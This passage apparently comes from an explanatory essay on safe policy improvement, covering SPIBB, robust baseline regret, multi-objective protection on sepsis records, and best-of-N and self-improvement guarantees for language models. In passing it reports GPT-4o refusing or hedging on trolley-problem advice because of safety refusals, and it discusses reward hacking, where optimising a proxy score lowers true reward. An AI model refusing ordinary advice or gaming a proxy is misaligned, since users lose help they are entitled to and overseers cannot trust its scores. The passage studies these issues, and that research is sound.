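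Results like these depend heavily on wording. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, asked GPT-4o about the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever kills one person to save several. When the question was "Should I pull the lever?", 14 per cent of responses were yes and 69 per cent gave no clear answer. When the question was whether pulling the lever is morally permissible, 99 per cent were yes. Himmelreich attributes the difference to safety refusals triggered by requests for advice. Even with the same wording, the share of yes answers had been 30 per cent nine days earlier.

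A reluctance to advise can have the same effect on someone waiting for advice as a judgment that inaction is better. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends going ahead with an operation if it is already scheduled and not arranging it if it is not, although the patient's condition is the same. Anyone who relies on such advice can check it by asking again with the default reversed.

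## Replacing an AI system's policy only when improvement is assured

Doing nothing is a poor default for a system that already does useful work. A hospital can keep its current way of treating patients, and a company can keep its current language model, while people look for something better. *Safe policy improvement* is the study of how good the evidence for a replacement must be. In this field, a *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of taking each action in each state, and the *baseline* is the policy already in use. The baseline serves as the default, as inaction does in low-impact designs.

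The evidence is usually a fixed set of records from running the baseline, with many examples of the actions it often takes and few of the others. A program that adopts whatever looks best in the records can easily choose an action that the baseline took only twice and that happened to go well both times.

### The lowest gain over the baseline

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, use the records to estimate how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. They put a margin of error around each estimate and treat every model within the margins as possible. If ρ(π, m) is the total reward that policy π would earn in model *m*, with later rewards discounted, and π₀ is the baseline, they look for the policy that maximises

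the minimum over possible models *m* of [ρ(π, m) − ρ(π₀, m)].

This is the minister's test with models in place of weights. The baseline itself scores zero, so the best policy cannot score less.

For an action with *N* recorded uses in a state, the margin is

√((2/N) · ln(S·A·2^S/δ)),

where *S* is the number of states and *A* the number of actions. With these margins, the true model is in the set with probability at least 1 − δ, and if it is, the chosen policy does at least as well as the baseline. The margin limits the total difference between two lists of probabilities, which can never exceed 2. With 25 states, four actions and δ = 0.05, an action needs 13 recorded uses in a state before the margin rules anything out, and about 5,000 before it falls to 0.1.

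Like the twofold test, earlier methods compared the new policy's worst result with the baseline's best. Petrik and colleagues show that this can reject a better policy. In their example, the new policy takes a better action than the baseline in a well-understood state and the same action in an uncertain one. It earns −9 when the baseline earns −10, and 11 when the baseline earns 10. The earlier methods reject it because its worst result, −9, is less than the baseline's best, 10, even though it earns one unit more in both cases.

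Sometimes only a random mixture of actions can assure a gain. In another example, one change gains 1 under the first of two models and nothing under the second, and another change does the reverse. Choosing between them with equal probability gains 0.5 on average under either model. The minister could likewise toss a coin between Reform 2, (+6, −4), and Reform 4, (−4, +6), for an expected change of (+1, +1). But either reform would leave one group four units worse off, so a minister who applied the inertia test again after the toss would refuse to carry out the result.

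The lowest gain over all the models is much harder to compute than the lowest gain over a range of weights. A policy's total reward is not linear in the model, because an error about one step affects every later step. Petrik and colleagues proved that finding the best policy by their standard is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every large problem. They therefore proposed an approximation that assumes the records describe the baseline's actions perfectly.

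The experiment used a simulated website with 36 customer states and averaged results over 40 runs. With few records, the approximation improved considerably on the baseline, while trusting the estimated model outright could do much worse than the baseline.

### Falling back where the records are thin

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, object that this approximation has no formal proof of safety. If the baseline takes every action at least occasionally, the approximation also ignores all the uncertainty. Their simpler method, SPIBB, counts how often each action appears in each state and copies the baseline's probability for any action whose count is below a threshold. It gives the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the threshold.

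Suppose a baseline chooses three treatments with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the records contain only two uses of the third. SPIBB keeps the third at 0.2 and gives the remaining 0.8 to the better of the other two. A variant may drop the third treatment if it looks worse, but may not use it more often than the baseline does. The variant has no guarantee, but it was safer and more effective than the original in most tests.

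For the original version, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true gain ≥ estimated gain − (4V/(1 − γ)) · √((2/N) · ln(2·S·A·2^S/δ)),

where *N* is now the threshold, *V* is the largest possible total reward and γ is the discount factor. The policy can therefore still do somewhat worse than the baseline.

In the main experiment, an agent had to cross a grid of 25 squares where its moves went in the intended direction only 75 per cent of the time. The baseline scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. Laroche and colleagues trained on randomly generated records 100,000 times. Ordinary learning beat the baseline on average but fairly often produced disastrous policies. Even the worst 1 per cent of the SPIBB variant's runs averaged above the baseline.

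The formula does not explain this success. With δ = 0.05 and a threshold of 20, which is one of the values used, it subtracts about 128 from the estimated gain on a task where no policy can earn more than 1. Reducing that amount to 0.1 would take about 33 million recorded uses of each action in each state. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the data needed for such guarantees as substantial, though *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) reduces the amount by using what designers already know about a problem's structure. The evidence that SPIBB is safe at practical thresholds comes mainly from experiments.

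SPIBB also depends heavily on its baseline. On random problems with a poor baseline, it was too cautious when there were few records, and ordinary learning did better. With a very good baseline, only the SPIBB methods were safe in their worst runs. The baseline also determines what the records contain. If it never takes an action, the count for that action stays at zero and SPIBB never adopts it, even if it is good. A school district that waits for evidence before trying a programme has the same problem.

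### Protecting several objectives at once

A single reward hides trade-offs between objectives. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) requires that, with probability above 1 − δ, a new policy falls no more than a small tolerance below the baseline on any objective. The user supplies a weight for each objective, but these weights only help to choose among the policies that meet this requirement, as in the second stage of Masatlioglu and Ok's theory.

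Satija and colleagues explain that a limit on the weighted total would not be enough, because a large gain on one objective can hide a loss on another. Similarly, Reform 2 is worth +1 at equal weights even though B loses four units.

They applied the method to records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The two objectives were survival and avoiding treatments that doctors had used fewer than ten times in a given state. The table compares their SPIBB-based method with one that optimises only the weighted total.

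| Weights on survival and on avoiding rare treatments | Method | Survival score (higher is better) | Rare-treatment penalty (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Doctors' own decisions | 64.78 | 13.58 |
| 1 and 0 | Weighted total only | 97.68 | 27.64 |
| 1 and 0 | Both objectives protected | 66.11 | 13.42 |
| 1 and 1 | Weighted total only | 87.17 | 2.41 |
| 1 and 1 | Both objectives protected | 86.77 | 2.53 |
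| 0 and 1 | Weighted total only | 58.27 | 0.04 |
| 0 and 1 | Both objectives protected | 76.07 | 0.07 |

Optimising survival alone doubled the penalty for rare treatments, and optimising the penalty alone reduced survival. The protected versions avoided both losses. But when only survival counted, the protected method reached 66.11 and missed a much better policy. The policy it found with equal weights scored 86.77 and met both of the method's requirements, since it did better than the doctors on both objectives.

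All these scores are estimates from past records, and Satija and colleagues warn that the policies are not ready for use on patients. In simulations of 100 random mazes, where the results could be checked directly, their methods stayed below the permitted failure rate of 10 per cent with anywhere from 10 to 2,000 recorded runs.

### Every objective or every weighting

Suppose a new policy changes the objectives by g₁, g₂, …, gₙ. If every change is above zero, then

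λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂ + … + λₙgₙ > 0

for any non-negative weights that are not all zero, because no term is negative and at least one is positive. A policy that improves every objective therefore improves every such weighted sum. The converse is also true if all non-negative weights are admissible. One admissible weighting then puts all the weight on the first objective, so the first objective must improve, and the same goes for each of the others.

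When the admissible set is narrower than the full range of weights, a reform can be an improvement at every admissible weight and still make one person worse off. Reform 1, (+4, −1), is worth at least 0.5 at every weight on A from 0.3 to 0.7, but B loses one unit. If the welfare of A and of B were the two objectives, Satija and colleagues' method would reject Reform 1 unless the tolerance were at least one unit, because protecting every objective amounts to applying the Pareto standard.

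A designer who wanted the inertia rule could instead use the total values at *w* = 0.3 and *w* = 0.7 as the objectives. Reform 1 would then pass and Reform 2 would fail. With more groups, there would be one objective for each corner of the admissible set.

### Language models and uncertain rewards

In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to best-of-*N* sampling, in which a language model writes *N* answers and a scoring program picks one. They treat a single answer as the baseline and estimate how much each larger *N* would improve the true result. They use a larger *N* only if a cautious lower estimate of its gain is above zero. With enough data, the chance of doing worse than the baseline is at most about α, a level the user sets.

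The caution is necessary because a higher score doesn't always mean a better answer. On a set of 1,319 mathematics problems, scores kept rising with *N*, while accuracy rose and then fell. Schweisthal and colleagues could measure the true gain because each problem has a correct answer.

Other systems revise their own prompts, memory and tools many times. A 5 per cent chance of error per revision is then too high, because if 20 useless revisions each have an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) instead limit the chance of ever accepting a revision that is not an improvement. Splitting a total of 5 per cent evenly over 20 tests would allow only 0.25 per cent for each, a limit strict enough that good revisions may fail too.

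Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, set a looser standard by limiting the expected share of accepted revisions that do unacceptable harm. Across three benchmarks and two language models, an average of 45.59 per cent of accepted revisions were inferior when any revision with a higher test score was accepted. Their method reduced this to 2.78 per cent and raised final scores by an average of 24.84 percentage points, more than the stricter statistical tests did.

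Inertia needs no such allowance for a series of changes, because each accepted option is better than the one before it at every admissible weight. A statistical test, by contrast, can be wrong at each step, and small tolerated losses can add up, so that ten revisions that each lose 0.1 lose 1 in total.

In all these cases someone can eventually measure the true result, but designers often have only a proxy for what they want, such as average traffic speed for short journeys. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define reward hacking as optimising a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a base policy, but getting less true reward than the base policy does. They prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward when a penalty keeps the new policy close to the base policy in how often it reaches each state and takes each action there. The more closely the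 proxy correlates with the true reward, the weaker the penalty needs to be. In tests on traffic, pandemic control, blood glucose and a language model, such penalties allowed the new policy to earn more true reward than the base policy.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) comes closer to using an admissible set of values. It covers language models trained with a *reward model*, a program that is itself trained to predict people's judgements of answers. The method looks for a policy that does well compared with a reference policy even under an unfavourable reward model that still fits these judgements. This is almost the inertia test, with reward models in place of weights.

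The two approaches differ in how a reward model gets into the set. Suppose nine of ten raters prefer short answers and the tenth prefers long ones. A reward model that matched only the tenth rater would predict the combined judgements badly, so it would have little effect on the search. Under inertia, that rater's view could block a change as long as the decision maker considered that view acceptable.

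### Uncertainty that more data can remove

Most of these methods assume that one model of the world is correct and that more data will bring the estimates closer to it. 1 − δ is the probability that the data produce a set containing this model. No such probability applies to the minister's range of weights, because the minister did not estimate that range from a sample.

More records can show how a policy affects each group, which is sometimes enough to settle the decision, but they can't determine how much weight each group should get.
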